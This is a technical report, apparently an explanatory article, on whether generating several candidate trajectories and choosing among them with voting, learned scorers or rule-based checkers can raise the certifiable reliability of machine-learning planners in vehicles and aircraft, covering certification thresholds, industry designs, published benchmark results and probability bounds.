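# Can sampling and selection raise the certifiable reliability of machine learning in vehicles and aircraft?

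## What is being sampled and selected, and what does certification ask for?

In sampling and selection, one component of a machine learning system produces several possible outputs and another picks the one to use. Language models can answer mathematics problems this way, and many research programs for self-driving cars use the method to choose a path. It often improves average results. But before a vehicle or an aircraft may carry passengers, its manufacturer has to convince an authority that dangerous failures are rare enough, and a method can improve a machine without making its safety easier to demonstrate.

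### A planner that draws sixteen trajectories

When a car approaches a parked van with a cyclist just beyond it, a neural-network planner can turn camera images and the car's own speed into a path for the next few seconds. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (Zhang, Leng and colleagues, 2026) studied three planners that use diffusion, which means they start from random noise and refine it in steps into a trajectory, a list of positions at set times. Different noise gives a different trajectory, so engineers can draw as many as they want for the same scene. Zhang and colleagues drew sixteen. The car can follow only one trajectory, and among the sixteen, some might pass the van with room to spare, others might brake behind it, and one might clip the cyclist.

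The planner here is the *generator*, each of the sixteen trajectories is a *candidate*, and whatever picks or rejects candidates is the *selector*. The same terms apply to an aircraft system that proposes several avoidance manoeuvres and flies one.

A selector can only choose from the candidates the generator has produced. *Coverage* is the probability that at least one of the N candidates is acceptable, and it rises as N grows. But Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, a paper on language models, point out that the chance of having a right answer in the pool can rise without raising the chance of returning it, because nothing in the pool marks which answer is right. Coverage also stays below 1, however large N is, if the generator never succeeds on some inputs. If the car's cameras miss the cyclist, all sixteen trajectories may run through the spot where the cyclist is,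 and generating another sixteen will not help.

### Voting, scoring and checking

The simplest selector is a vote. With language models, the system returns the most common final answer among the samples. Trajectories almost never coincide exactly, so the voting rule that Zhang and colleagues tested takes the candidate closest to the average of all sixteen. A vote needs no training and no knowledge of driving. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) notes that, for language models, it fails when the majority settles on a wrong answer. With trajectories, it can fail even when most candidates are safe. Suppose ten candidates pass two metres to the left of an obstacle, five pass two metres to its right, and one drives straight at it. The average path runs about 0.6 metres left of the obstacle's centre, so the rule selects the candidate that crashes.

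A *learned scorer* is a selector trained from data to give each candidate a score. The car then follows the candidate with the highest score, a procedure called *best-of-N*. According to *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the strongest planners that go directly from sensor data to trajectories work this way, with a scorer trained to imitate a measure of driving quality. Machine learning papers often call such a scorer a "verifier", which overstates what it does, since its score is only an estimate.

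A good scorer can pick out a correct but rare candidate that a vote would miss. It can also choose badly from a pool that contains something better, a problem that Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to reduce in *DriveTTO*. If all sixteen trajectories are dangerous, the top-ranked one is dangerous too. Scorers also tend to use information that the generator has already used. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the scorer receives the same scene information as the planner. The scorers that Zhang and colleagues built go further and use the planner's own internal activations.

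A *checker* accepts or rejects each candidate by an explicit rule that engineers can verify, meaning that they can read the rule, work out what it guarantees, and confirm that the program implements it. For example, a rule might reject any trajectory along which the car could not stop before the nearest detected obstacle. A checker may reject every candidate, so it needs a *fallback*, a simple action such as a safe stop. *CoSel* (2026) works similarly. It always adds a stopping option to the pool, tests the candidates, and drives the passing candidate closest to the planner's original choice. However, its test relies on estimated probabilities of collision, so it is not a checker in the strict sense. *MeanFuser* (2026) lists planners that do use handwritten scoring functions or rules about the map, but they use them to rank candidates, not to accept or reject them.

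Two rates describe any selector that accepts or rejects candidates. The *true-accept rate* is the probability that it accepts a correct candidate, and the *false-accept rate* is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a checker that rejects every trajectory has a false-accept rate of zero, but the car can't move.

### A claim, the evidence for it, and a judge

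*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) adopts a definition of certification as a process in which an outside party confirms in writing that a product, service or way of working meets the requirements set for it. Certification requires a claim about failures, evidence for the claim, and someone other than the maker to judge the evidence. For large aircraft in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges the evidence. Under the FAA's guidance document *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the manufacturer identifies what can fail and how bad the effects would be, then chooses how to show compliance, for instance by analysis or by tests on the ground, in flight or in a simulator. The manufacturer must then obtain a finding of compliance from the FAA.

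Road vehicles are moving towards a similar arrangement. Under United Nations rules from June 2026, manufacturers must provide evidence that an automated driving system "poses no unreasonable risk" (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*) and must run safety processes that auditors examine. A *safety case* is the structured argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft rules, describes it as the manufacturer's way of showing that it has defined its safety objectives, dealt with the hazards and tested the system enough for its intended scope.

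The FAA sorts aircraft failure conditions by severity and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each class. A minor condition, such as a slight loss of safety margin, may occur about once in a thousand hours. The limit is once in 100,000 hours for a major condition and once in ten million for a hazardous one. A catastrophic condition, meaning multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, may occur about once in a billion hours, or roughly 114,000 years of continuous flight.

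The one-in-a-billion figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. Concorde's systems should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million flight hours. Adding up the risks from every hazard on the aircraft proved impractical, so the authority assumed there were no more than a hundred ways systems could fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the allowance, or one in a billion flight hours. This limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the whole aircraft.

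The FAA will not accept even a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, and it counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. A generator and a selector that both miss the same cyclist would therefore count as one failure unless the applicant showed that the two misses were independent.

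Software has long been treated differently. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that aviation guidelines deliberately assign software no failure probability. They call instead for rigorous development, to find and correct mistakes before the aircraft flies. An *assurance level* is a grade of that rigour, and it rises with how severe the consequences of the component's failure would be. A high level describes how engineers built the program, and no formula converts it into a failure rate.

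Learned components do not fit this scheme easily, because their behaviour comes from training data rather than rules that a programmer wrote. A specification has to cover the data and the training as well as the code. Tambon and colleagues found in 2021 that no certification method for machine learning yet existed. Pai expects authorities to ask for both an assurance level and a numerical safety objective as evidence for learned components.

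Every such claim also needs a scope. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system is specified to work, for example dry motorways in daylight. The concept is central to the guidance that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency is developing for learned components, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes its own format for describing the domain because developers have had so little instruction on how to do so. Pai stresses that the description must cover how often different inputs occur, as well as which conditions are permitted. For example, a planner that fails in one dry scene in a million and one rainy scene in 10,000 fails about twice per million scenes if 1% of scenes are rainy. If 30% are rainy, the same code fails about 31 times per million.

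### Scores, true reliability and what a developer can show

Three quantities are easy to confuse when a system includes a selector. *Average benchmark performance* is the mean score over a fixed collection of test scenes. Zhang and colleagues scored two of their planners by multiplying a factor for avoiding at-fault collisions, a factor for staying on the drivable area, and a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress along the route (5) and comfort (2). A car can raise this score by moving along the route faster, without becoming safer.

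*True reliability* is how rarely the system actually fails in its operational design domain. Pai defines a learned model's failure probability as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs to which it responds wrongly. Developers can only estimate this number through testing, because nobody knows exactly how likely each input is. Pai calculates that a test needs 26,393 independent samples for there to be less than a one-in-a-thousand chance that the measured error rate is more than 1.2 percentage points from the true one.

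*Certifiable reliability* is the reliability that a developer can demonstrate to an authority with the available evidence. It can be far lower than the true reliability, and it can stay the same while the other two quantities change. In an invented example, a selector favours candidates that make more progress. This raises the progress term from 0.8 to 0.9 in every scene and happens to halve the true rate of dangerous trajectories. The developer tests the planner with and without the selector on 10,000 independent scenes that fairly represent the domain.

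| | One trajectory, no selector | Sixteen trajectories and a selector |
|---|---|---|
| Average benchmark score (out of 100) | 91.7 | 95.8 |
| True rate of dangerous trajectories | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Dangerous trajectories in the test | 0 | 0 |
| Rate demonstrated with 95% confidence | below about 1 in 3,300 | below about 1 in 3,300 |

The last row follows from the row above it. If the true rate were one in 3,300, a test of 10,000 scenes would come out clean only about 5% of the time, so a clean test rules out any higher rate with 95% confidence. The test cannot distinguish a rate of one in 100,000 from one in 200,000. It would also probably miss a selector that raised the rate to one in 50,000, because it would still come out clean about four times in five. If each scene lasts four seconds, 10,000 scenes cover only about eleven hours of driving. More scenes would strengthen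 the claim, and so might another kind of evidence, such as a proof about a checker.

### Three meanings of independence

Arguments for adding a selector usually lean on the word "independent", which has at least three meanings here.

Two failures are statistically independent when the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities. In an example from Pai, a camera system on a taxiing aircraft looks for "No Entry" signs in twelve successive images and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least six. Pai sets the chance of missing the sign at one in ten per image and assumes that the misses are independent. His formula then gives about one chance in 20,000 of failing to confirm a sign that is there. If glare spoiled either all twelve images or none of them, the same miss rate would give one chance in ten. A *common-cause failure* is a single cause, such as the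 glare, that makes several supposedly redundant components fail together. A *blind spot* is a class of errors that a component systematically makes or misses, and one shared by the generator and selector has the same effect as the glare.

Independence can also mean that components are developed separately, with different teams, code, training data or sensors. Developers do this in the hope that failures will be statistically independent, but it does not guarantee that they will be. If two companies train networks on the same public driving recordings, and those recordings include few cyclists at night, both networks may well be poor at seeing cyclists at night. The FAA warns that the independence assumed in a safety calculation may not exist in practice. It describes an analysis to confirm the assumption, which looks for errors in specification, design, manufacture and maintenance that could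 make several components fail together.

In the remaining sense, evidence is independent when someone other than the developer gathers it. This makes a measurement easier to trust but does not change the system being measured. A manufacturer could buy its planner from one firm and its scorer from another, pay an outside laboratory to test the pair, and still have two components that miss the same cyclist.

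## What does selection achieve in driving systems today?

Companies with automated vehicles on public roads describe where their software uses a selector, but they generally don't report how often the selector makes mistakes. Academic researchers report error rates, mostly for planners that have never controlled a car.

### Selectors in commercial vehicles

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, calls its design a Proposer-Ranker. Bagnell (2024) describes it in *AI Alignment*, a post on the company's website. One stage proposes a broad set of possible behaviours, limited to trajectories that a truck could physically drive, and another ranks them. The truck begins to follow the top-ranked behaviour, then repeats the process with new sensor data, many times per second. The ranking comes mostly from a scoring function that Aurora trains on recordings of expert drivers, so that what the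 experts did comes out as the most probable choice.

Aurora's engineers also write explicit rules, which they call invariants, into the software. *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (Urmson, 2024) gives the example of stopping at red lights. Another rule, enforced during ranking, is that the truck must not avoid one collision by causing another. Many of the rules deal with events such as wrong-way traffic, which expert drivers rarely encounter, so recordings cover them poorly.

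An invariant resembles a checker, but it depends on what the truck perceives. Bagnell points out that engineers can write a rule against leaving the roadway only if the software has a meaningful notion of "roadway". If the truck perceives the edge of the road a metre too far to the right, a correctly programmed rule will allow a trajectory onto the verge. Bagnell and Urmson do not say whether the proposing and ranking stages share perception or training data, or what the truck does when every proposal breaks a rule.

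Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, adds a validation layer on board the car. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes this layer as separate from the generative model whose trajectories it verifies. But the company also says that the onboard software mirrors the structure of its "foundation model", in which the same decoder generates trajectories and produces signals for validating them. The decoder also predicts what other road users will do. It takes input from two networks, one that combines camera, lidar and radar data and another that interprets camera images using general knowledge about the world.

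If the layer relies on the decoder's signals, it will probably miss any cyclist the decoder missed. Waymo does not disclose whether the layer uses any other information, whether it applies rules or a learned score, or how often it rejects a trajectory.

Waymo uses the same foundation model for its driving software, the Simulator in which it tests that software, and the Critic, which searches driving logs for poor behaviour. Waymo adapts the model separately to each task, so the three may not share every weakness. Still, an object that the foundation model represents badly could cause errors in all three at once. Waymo's mileage record is a different kind of evidence, because crashes on real roads would reveal such a weakness even if the Critic missed it.

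NVIDIA uses a selector to choose between two complete driving systems rather than among samples from one. Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026), a transcript of a speech by chief executive Jensen Huang, describes a learned model called Alpamayo running alongside a conventional system whose decisions engineers can trace. A "policy and safety evaluator" lets Alpamayo drive when it is confident that Alpamayo can handle the situation safely, and otherwise returns control to the conventional system. In a product brief, NVIDIA (2025) calls the two results a validated plan and a fallback plan. NVIDIA also surrounds the learned model with what it calls deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking.

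The Mercedes-Benz CLA carries this pair of systems. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* states that they provide redundancy in sensing, planning and execution, and NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* pairs Alpamayo with "independent safety checks". NVIDIA does not explain in any of these accounts what makes the checks independent. It does not say whether both systems read the same cameras, whether their perception networks learned from the same recordings, or how the evaluator measures confidence. The last omission may be the most important, because a learned model that has missed a cyclist can be very confident that the road is empty. If the evaluator relies on that confidence, it will not hand over to the conventional system even if that system has detected the cyclist.

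Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, describes in *True Redundancy* how it built one development vehicle that can drive on cameras alone and another that can drive on radar and lidar alone. Its production design combines the two subsystems. Each subsystem builds its own model of the surroundings, and Mobileye applies its formal safety rules to each one separately.

Mobileye uses a method called Primary-Guardian-Fallback to combine systems that disagree. The primary produces an answer, the guardian checks whether it is valid, and the fallback takes over if the guardian rejects it. In Mobileye's braking example, the camera is the primary, the radar is the guardian and the lidar is the fallback. The car follows the camera if the radar confirms its answer, and otherwise follows the lidar. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the same as a majority vote among the three, but the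 method also works for questions that a majority vote cannot always settle, such as where a lane runs.

Mobileye states a theorem that if each system in this arrangement fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combined system fails with probability of order ε². At least two of the three systems have to fail for the combination to fail, so if each fails once in a thousand decisions, the combination fails at most about three times in a million. A common cause that affects both the primary and the guardian, such as heavy spray, could remove most of that benefit.

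Mobileye argues that dividing the system by sensor type makes the subsystems more independent. It multiplies their miss probabilities to get the chance that both miss a critical object. The division removes some shared causes of failure, since fading light impairs a camera but not a radar. But both subsystems could still miss an object because of a gap in training recordings or labels that they share. Mobileye gives no measured rate of joint misses with its theorem or this calculation.

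### Sixteen extra trajectories from the same planner

In *Greedy Decoding Hides Good Plans*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured what selection adds to an unchanged planner. They used three vision-language models, networks that process both images and text: Cosmos-Reason2 (two billion parameters), Qwen3-VL (eight billion) and Alpamayo-1.5 (ten billion). Each model takes images from three front cameras and the car's motion over the past four seconds, then produces a trajectory for the next five seconds piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence.

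Planners of this type normally use greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest next piece at every step. The resulting trajectory can be unlikely as a whole. Suppose a car is waiting at a stop sign, and in each half-second the planner assigns a 20% probability to setting off and 80% to waiting. Under greedy decoding, the planner picks waiting all ten times in five seconds, and the car never moves. But the probability of waiting the full five seconds is only about 11%, so about nine in ten random samples would set off. Bao and colleagues found this pattern in real data. At stop signs, 68% of the recorded cars set off within five seconds, but at widely varying moments, and the planners often stayed put under greedy decoding.

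Bao and colleagues' method, Sample-and-Verify, draws 16 trajectories at random and adds the greedy one. A learned scorer, a small neural network with two hidden layers of 128 units, then rates each candidate. They trained the scorer to predict which candidates come closest to the path actually taken by the car that recorded the scene. The system keeps the greedy trajectory unless another candidate outscores it by a set margin.

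Bao and colleagues measured displacement error, the average distance between the planned and logged positions over five seconds, on 1,916 moments from a Waymo dataset. On another 456 moments, they used a score based on human ratings of alternative trajectories, where the best-rated trajectories scored about 9. The table gives each result with greedy decoding and then with the scorer. The counts of failed and false starts were converted from the percentages they report.

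| | Cosmos-Reason2 | Qwen3-VL | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement error | 2.06 → 1.74 m | 2.05 → 1.72 m | 1.79 → 1.52 m |
| Error of the closest candidate in the pool | 0.90 m | 0.91 m | 0.70 m |
| Human-based score | 7.56 → 7.47 | 7.54 → 7.49 | 7.81 → 7.90 |
| Failed starts (82 moments) | 69 → 14 | 34 → 17 | 35 → 25 |
| False starts (22 moments) | 1 → 7 | 3 → 8 | 2 → 6 |

Displacement error fell by about 15% for all three planners, while the human-based score barely changed, falling slightly for two of them. On the dataset's official test of 1,505 moments, Alpamayo-1.5's human-based score improved from 7.74 to 7.81, and its displacement error fell from 2.99 to 2.68 metres.

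The two measures differ because the logged path is one of several good ways to drive. A car that leaves a junction two seconds after the recorded driver did may be driving well, but it will have a large displacement error. When Bao and colleagues trained the scorer for Cosmos-Reason2 to put more weight on closeness to the logged path, its displacement error fell, but so did its human-based score.

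The pool also contained much better trajectories than those the scorer chose. For Cosmos-Reason2, the candidate closest to the logged path had an average error of 0.90 metres. The scorer reduced the error from 2.06 to 1.74 metres, which is 28% of the possible improvement. The other two planners achieved 29% and 25%. No real selector could achieve the full improvement, because finding the closest candidate requires knowing the logged path in advance.

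The gap was even harder to close on NAVSIM, a benchmark of 12,146 short scenes that uses the product of collision, drivable-area and progress terms described earlier. The three other planners that Bao and colleagues tested there scored between 85.8 and 89.9 out of 100 with greedy decoding. Choosing the best candidate in every pool would have raised the scores to between 94.8 and 96.1, but a scorer trained specifically to predict the NAVSIM score changed them by only +0.01, −0.27 and +0.75 points.

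Voting did not work either. Bao and colleagues tried the average of the samples, the sample that agreed best with the others, and a majority vote on whether to set off. On the Waymo dataset, all three scored below greedy decoding on the human-based measure for every planner. When the recorded car stayed still, 40–42% of the sampled trajectories set off. Choosing the sample that agreed best with the others reduced failed starts but introduced false starts.

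### Trading failed starts for false starts

A failed start is when the planner remains stopped but the trajectory the raters liked best starts moving, and a false start is the reverse. For Cosmos-Reason2, the scorer cut failed starts from 84% to 17% but raised false starts from 5% to 32%.

A safety assessment cannot treat the two errors as equal, because a false start can do much more harm than a failed start. A failed start usually just delays the car, though it can surprise a driver behind. A false start can take the car into a junction in front of crossing traffic, or onto a crossing that someone is using. Not every false start is dangerous, since Bao and colleagues count any trajectory that covers more than three metres in five seconds as a false start if the raters preferred to stay.

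The scorer reduces failed starts but adds false starts, so its value depends on how much more harmful a false start is. For Cosmos-Reason2, it removed 55 failed starts and added 6 false ones, which reduced total harm only if a false start is, on average, less than about nine times as harmful as a failed start. The limit is about 3.4 times for Qwen3-VL and 2.5 times for Alpamayo-1.5.

These limits also depend on how often a stationary car should wait. The rated moments contain nearly four times as many cases where the car should start as cases where it should wait. In the larger set of 1,916 moments, the stationary car waited 238 times and started 119 times. If the same error rates applied there, the limit for Cosmos-Reason2 would fall to about 1.2, and the other two planners would make more errors in total with the scorer than without it. By this rough calculation, a different mix of traffic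 could reverse the conclusion even if the software stayed the same.

The false-start rates are also very uncertain, because they rest on 22 moments. Seven false starts in 22 is consistent with a true rate from about 14% to 55%. It is more believable that false starts increased than that they increased by the amount measured. They rose for all three planners, although all three faced the same 22 moments. The larger set shows a similar effect. In the 238 cases where the recorded car waited, the average displacement error more than doubled for every planner, from 0.21 to 0.50 metres for Cosmos-Reason2. Bao and colleagues explain that the scorer sometimes chose a trajectory that crept forward or set off.

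The average can therefore improve even as the errors that matter most to an authority increase. Under aviation's severity classes, a delay and a collision would have separate limits, so a manufacturer could not offset more collisions with fewer delays.

### Errors the scorer cannot detect

For each candidate, the scorer in Sample-and-Verify receives the speed, acceleration and heading, how well the candidate agrees with the rest of the pool, and the likelihood the planner assigned to it. It also receives the car's recent motion and the navigation command, but no camera images.

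If two scenes produce the same pool, the same likelihoods and the same recent motion, the scorer makes the same choice in both, even if a pedestrian crossing is empty in one and a child is on it in the other. Information about the child can reach the scorer only through the planner. If the planner detects the child, many of its samples will probably brake, and the scorer can take account of that, but if the planner misses the child, nothing in the candidates indicates that anyone is there. The same applies to a red light the planner misclassifies as green, a closed lane it treats as open, or debris it fails to detect.

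In one of the successes that Bao and colleagues show, a car is waiting at a green light. Greedy decoding keeps it there, while the scorer selects a trajectory that moves off. The choice is correct, but the scorer had no access to the colour of the light. If the planner had produced the same pool of trajectories at a red light, the scorer would have selected the same trajectory and the car would have run the light.

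The scorer mostly detects errors in the motion itself, such as a trajectory that does not fit the car's current speed or that accelerates abruptly. When Bao and colleagues removed either the candidates' motion or the car's own motion from the inputs, displacement error rose by 0.16 to 0.28 metres. Removing information about the rest of the pool raised it by less than 0.1 metres. A scorer trained only on candidates from Cosmos-Reason2 also worked almost as well on the other two planners. This suggests it had learned general patterns in how cars move rather than how any particular planner misreads a scene.

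This scorer therefore offers almost no protection when the system misses a pedestrian. It might choose a slower trajectory by chance, but it has no information that would make it do so when a pedestrian is there. The design is also too slow for real-time use with 16 samples, which took 4.1 to 4.7 times as long as greedy decoding on a data-centre processor. Four samples took a little over twice as long as greedy decoding and brought a smaller improvement, from 2.06 to 1.86 metres for Cosmos-Reason2.

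### Selectors with more information

Giving the selector camera images should help with some of these errors. *DriveVer* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that uses four cameras to evaluate a single trajectory from a planner, rather than to choose among samples. One part of the network estimates whether the trajectory would score below the average human driver on NAVSIM. If that estimate exceeds 0.75, another part shifts the trajectory toward where it predicts a human would have driven. He, Luo and colleagues trained the network on 14,000 scenes, each with 16 trajectories of varying quality.

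The network is small, with 34 million parameters, and corrects a trajectory in 80 milliseconds. In the examples He and colleagues show, it moves a planner's path away from parked vehicles and a bus. A scorer without images could hardly do this reliably. The average gains were modest, with the NAVSIM score rising by 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 points across four planners.

Most of the gain came from driving further along the route. For a planner called AdaThinkDrive, the progress term rose from 84.4 to 87.3, while the time-to-collision term fell from 95.2 to 94.5 and the term for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 98.4 to 98.2. The time-to-collision term fell for all four planners, though it hardly changed on a later version of the benchmark. The at-fault collision term rose for one planner, stayed level for another and fell by 0.2 points for the other two. Over roughly 12,000 scenes, a fall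 of 0.2 points corresponds to about two dozen more collisions if each one loses the scene's full collision score.

*DriveVer* also shows how easily a generator and a selector can end up sharing components. Its image encoder, which turns camera images into numbers for the rest of the network, comes from DrivoR, one of the four planners in the test. DrivoR was also the planner that improved by only 0.1 points. The shared encoder may have limited the gain, but DrivoR also started with the highest score and so had the least room to improve. The results cannot separate these two explanations.

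Another approach is to simulate the consequences of each candidate before choosing. *Post-Training and Test-Time Scaling of Generative Agent Behavior Models* (Seong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this with a model that generates the movements of all the road users in a scene. The model produces several possible futures, and the selector penalises those in which the car collides or accelerates hard. The car carries out only the first step of the best one, then repeats the procedure.

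Unlike Bao and colleagues' scorer, this selector checks directly for collisions, but only within the model's own predictions. The generator and the selector both rely on these predictions by design, so an error in them affects both. If the model wrongly predicts that an oncoming van will give way, the generator will propose turning in front of it, and the selector will find no collision because the van stops in the prediction.

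Seong and colleagues tested the selection method in a separate simulator, on two manoeuvres at intersections. When the model generated a whole trajectory, the car always reached its goal. When it had to replan at every step, the car covered only 76% of the distance while going straight and 45% while turning right, because small deviations accumulated and successive plans were inconsistent. Sampling that favoured candidates consistent with the previous plan increased progress by more than 17% and reduced acceleration by up to 35%. The paper's introduction gives different averages, 43% and 37%. The evidence covers only these two manoeuvres and does not include a collision rate.

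The paper also reports that retraining the generator, without a selector, reduced collisions by more than 40%. The retraining used reinforcement learning that penalised collisions, and it lowered the collision rate from 4.8% to 2.7%. This suggests that a developer with a reliable way to identify collisions in simulation may gain more from using it in training than on the road.

Robotics researchers also use extra computation at run time. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which planning improves a robot's decisions without permanently changing its model.

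### Average scores and rare crashes

None of these experiments can show whether selection makes severe crashes rarer. Displacement error does not depend on what is in the car's path. A trajectory that ends 1.5 metres short of the logged position on an empty road has the same final error as one that ends 1.5 metres to the side, where a cyclist is riding. The NAVSIM score includes collisions but not their severity.

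NAVSIM is also too small to reveal rare failures, as was the 10,000-scene test in the earlier example. A failure that occurs once in a million scenes has about a 1% chance of appearing in NAVSIM's 12,146 scenes.

Benchmarks can compensate by concentrating on difficult situations, as the Waymo dataset does. This reveals more errors per scene but makes the error rates hard to convert into failures per hour, because the benchmark does not reflect how often each situation occurs on the road.

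Most of the tests are also open-loop, meaning that the car never carries out the trajectory or faces its consequences. NAVSIM estimates the outcome over a few seconds, but other road users do not react to the car. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that better open-loop results may not lead to better driving. The difference Seong and colleagues found between generating one trajectory and replanning at every step shows how large the discrepancy can be.

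A selector's effect on collisions could be tested in scenes where crashes are likely. Seong and colleagues took the tenth of their scenes in which the original model was most likely to crash, and measured a collision rate of 24.9% before retraining and 17.1% afterwards. When collisions are that frequent, a few thousand scenes are enough to compare two systems. Running the same scenes with and without a selector would show whether it prevents the crashes that its generator tends to cause, but not how often such scenes arise in traffic.

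## How far can an imperfect selector raise reliability?

Driving benchmarks are too small to show how selection affects rare failures, but some limits follow from probability theory. If a selector accepts even a few wrong candidates, drawing more candidates raises reliability only up to a limit, which depends on how often the generator and the selector make mistakes.

### Drawing until the selector accepts

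Suppose a planner proposes one trajectory at a time. The car follows the first one the selector accepts, or uses its fallback if the selector rejects N in a row. Let p be the probability that a candidate is correct, t the true-accept rate and f the false-accept rate. The probability that a candidate is correct and the selector accepts it is a = pt. The probability that the selector accepts a candidate, correct or not, is s = pt + (1 − p)f.

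For the system to return a correct candidate on the third draw, the selector must reject the first two, with probability (1 − s)², and then accept a correct one, with probability a. Adding up the same product for every draw from the first to the Nth gives

success = a + (1 − s)a + (1 − s)²a + … + (1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹a = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same formula for a system that draws all N candidates and picks at random among those the selector accepts. The two procedures are equivalent because picking at random amounts to shuffling the candidates and taking the first one the selector accepts.

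The factor 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ is the probability that the selector accepts at least one of the N candidates, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The other factor, a/s, is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. It does not depend on N, so the probability of success cannot exceed a/s however many candidates are sampled.

If a planner is right 99% of the time and a selector accepts 95% of correct candidates and 1% of wrong ones, the probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted is a = 0.9405, and the probability that a candidate is accepted is s = 0.9406.

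| Maximum draws | Correct candidate used | Wrong candidate used | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.05% | 0.0100% | 5.94% |
| 2 | 99.64% | 0.0106% | 0.35% |
| 4 | 99.988% | 0.0106% | 0.001% |
| 16 | 99.989% | 0.0106% | practically never |

Without a selector, the car would follow a wrong trajectory once in 100 decisions. The selector reduces this to about once in 10,000 with a single draw. Further draws make the fallback less frequent, which is useful in traffic, but slightly raise the chance of following a wrong trajectory.

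With a single draw, the selector also lowers the share of correct outputs, from 99% to 94%, because it rejects some good trajectories and has nothing to replace them with. Iyengar found this effect in AI agents that repair software. With one attempt per problem, rejecting repairs that a learned scorer rated low cut the share of solved problems from 32.5% to 25.1%. Iyengar counts every rejection without a replacement as a failure. A car's safety assessment has to count needless stops and wrong trajectories separately, so it needs both of the table's last two columns.

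### From one in 10,000 to one in a billion

When errors are rare, the share of accepted candidates that are wrong is close to (1 − p)f/(pt). To reduce it to one in a billion with the same planner and true-accept rate, the false-accept rate f would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10 million. Raising the true-accept rate t hardly helps, because even a selector that accepted every correct candidate would leave an error rate of about 1 in 10,000. The developer could instead keep the selector and improve the planner, but a selector with a 1% false-accept rate reduces the error rate only by a factor of about 100, so the planner could be wrong only once in about 10 million decisions.

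The aviation limit of one in a billion applies per flight hour, not per decision. A planner that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If each decision carried a separate one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, one would occur about every 28,000 hours. Meeting the aviation limit would require an error rate of about 3 in 100 trillion per decision.

Real errors are unlikely to be isolated like this. At the ceiling in the example, the planner follows a wrong trajectory about 3.8 times an hour. If these errors are isolated, a new decision replaces each one a tenth of a second later, and the car may barely leave its course. But if the car fails to detect a cyclist for three seconds, the planner makes 30 wrong decisions in a row. At the same average error rate, such an episode would happen about every eight hours, and any of them could end in a collision. To convert a rate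 per decision into a rate per hour, a developer needs to know how many decisions the planner makes, how long errors last and how often they cause harm.

### Scenes where every candidate is wrong

The calculation so far gives every candidate in every scene the same 99% chance of being correct. Iyengar assumes only that candidates are independent within each task, applies the formula to each task separately and averages the results. The two methods give very different results when some tasks are much harder than others. The language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

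A driving scene with an undetected obstacle is a problem of this kind. If the planner has not detected a cyclist, p may be zero in that scene, and then accepting any candidate is a mistake. The selector should reject all N candidates so that the car uses its fallback, but the probability that it accepts at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, which increases with every draw.

Compare two planners that are both right 99% of the time on average. One has a 1% chance of error on each candidate in every scene. The other is always right in 99% of scenes and always wrong in the remaining 1%. Both use the same selector as before, and its errors on different candidates are independent.

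| Maximum draws | Wrong candidate accepted in a scene where all are wrong | Wrong candidate used overall, errors spread evenly | Wrong candidate used overall, errors concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.010% | 0.010% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.011% | 0.039% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 0.011% | 0.149% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 0.011% | 0.474% |

With one draw, the two planners are equally safe. With 64 draws, the planner whose errors are concentrated follows a wrong trajectory about 45 times as often as the other. If N kept growing, the error rate of the planner with concentrated errors would return to 1%, the same as without a selector. A developer who knew only the average values of p, t and f could not tell which column applied.

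One remedy is to make the selector stricter as N grows. To keep the chance of a false acceptance in these scenes at 1% over 64 draws, f would have to be about 1 in 6,400 per candidate. A stricter threshold usually rejects more correct candidates too, so the car would use its fallback more often. Another remedy is to limit the number of draws.

The rise from 1% to 47% depends on the selector's errors being independent from one candidate to the next. If all 64 trajectories pass through the cyclist's position, the selector will probably reject all of them if it has detected the cyclist and accept the first if it has not. Extra draws then do no harm, but the 1% figure is probably too low, because a developer measures f over all kinds of wrong candidates, including easily rejected ones that leave the road or brake absurdly hard. If the selector uses the same cameras as the planner and misses 60%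 of the cyclists that the planner misses, then f is about 60% in these scenes. The car would follow a wrong trajectory in 0.6% of all scenes, even with a single draw.

### Adding independent checks

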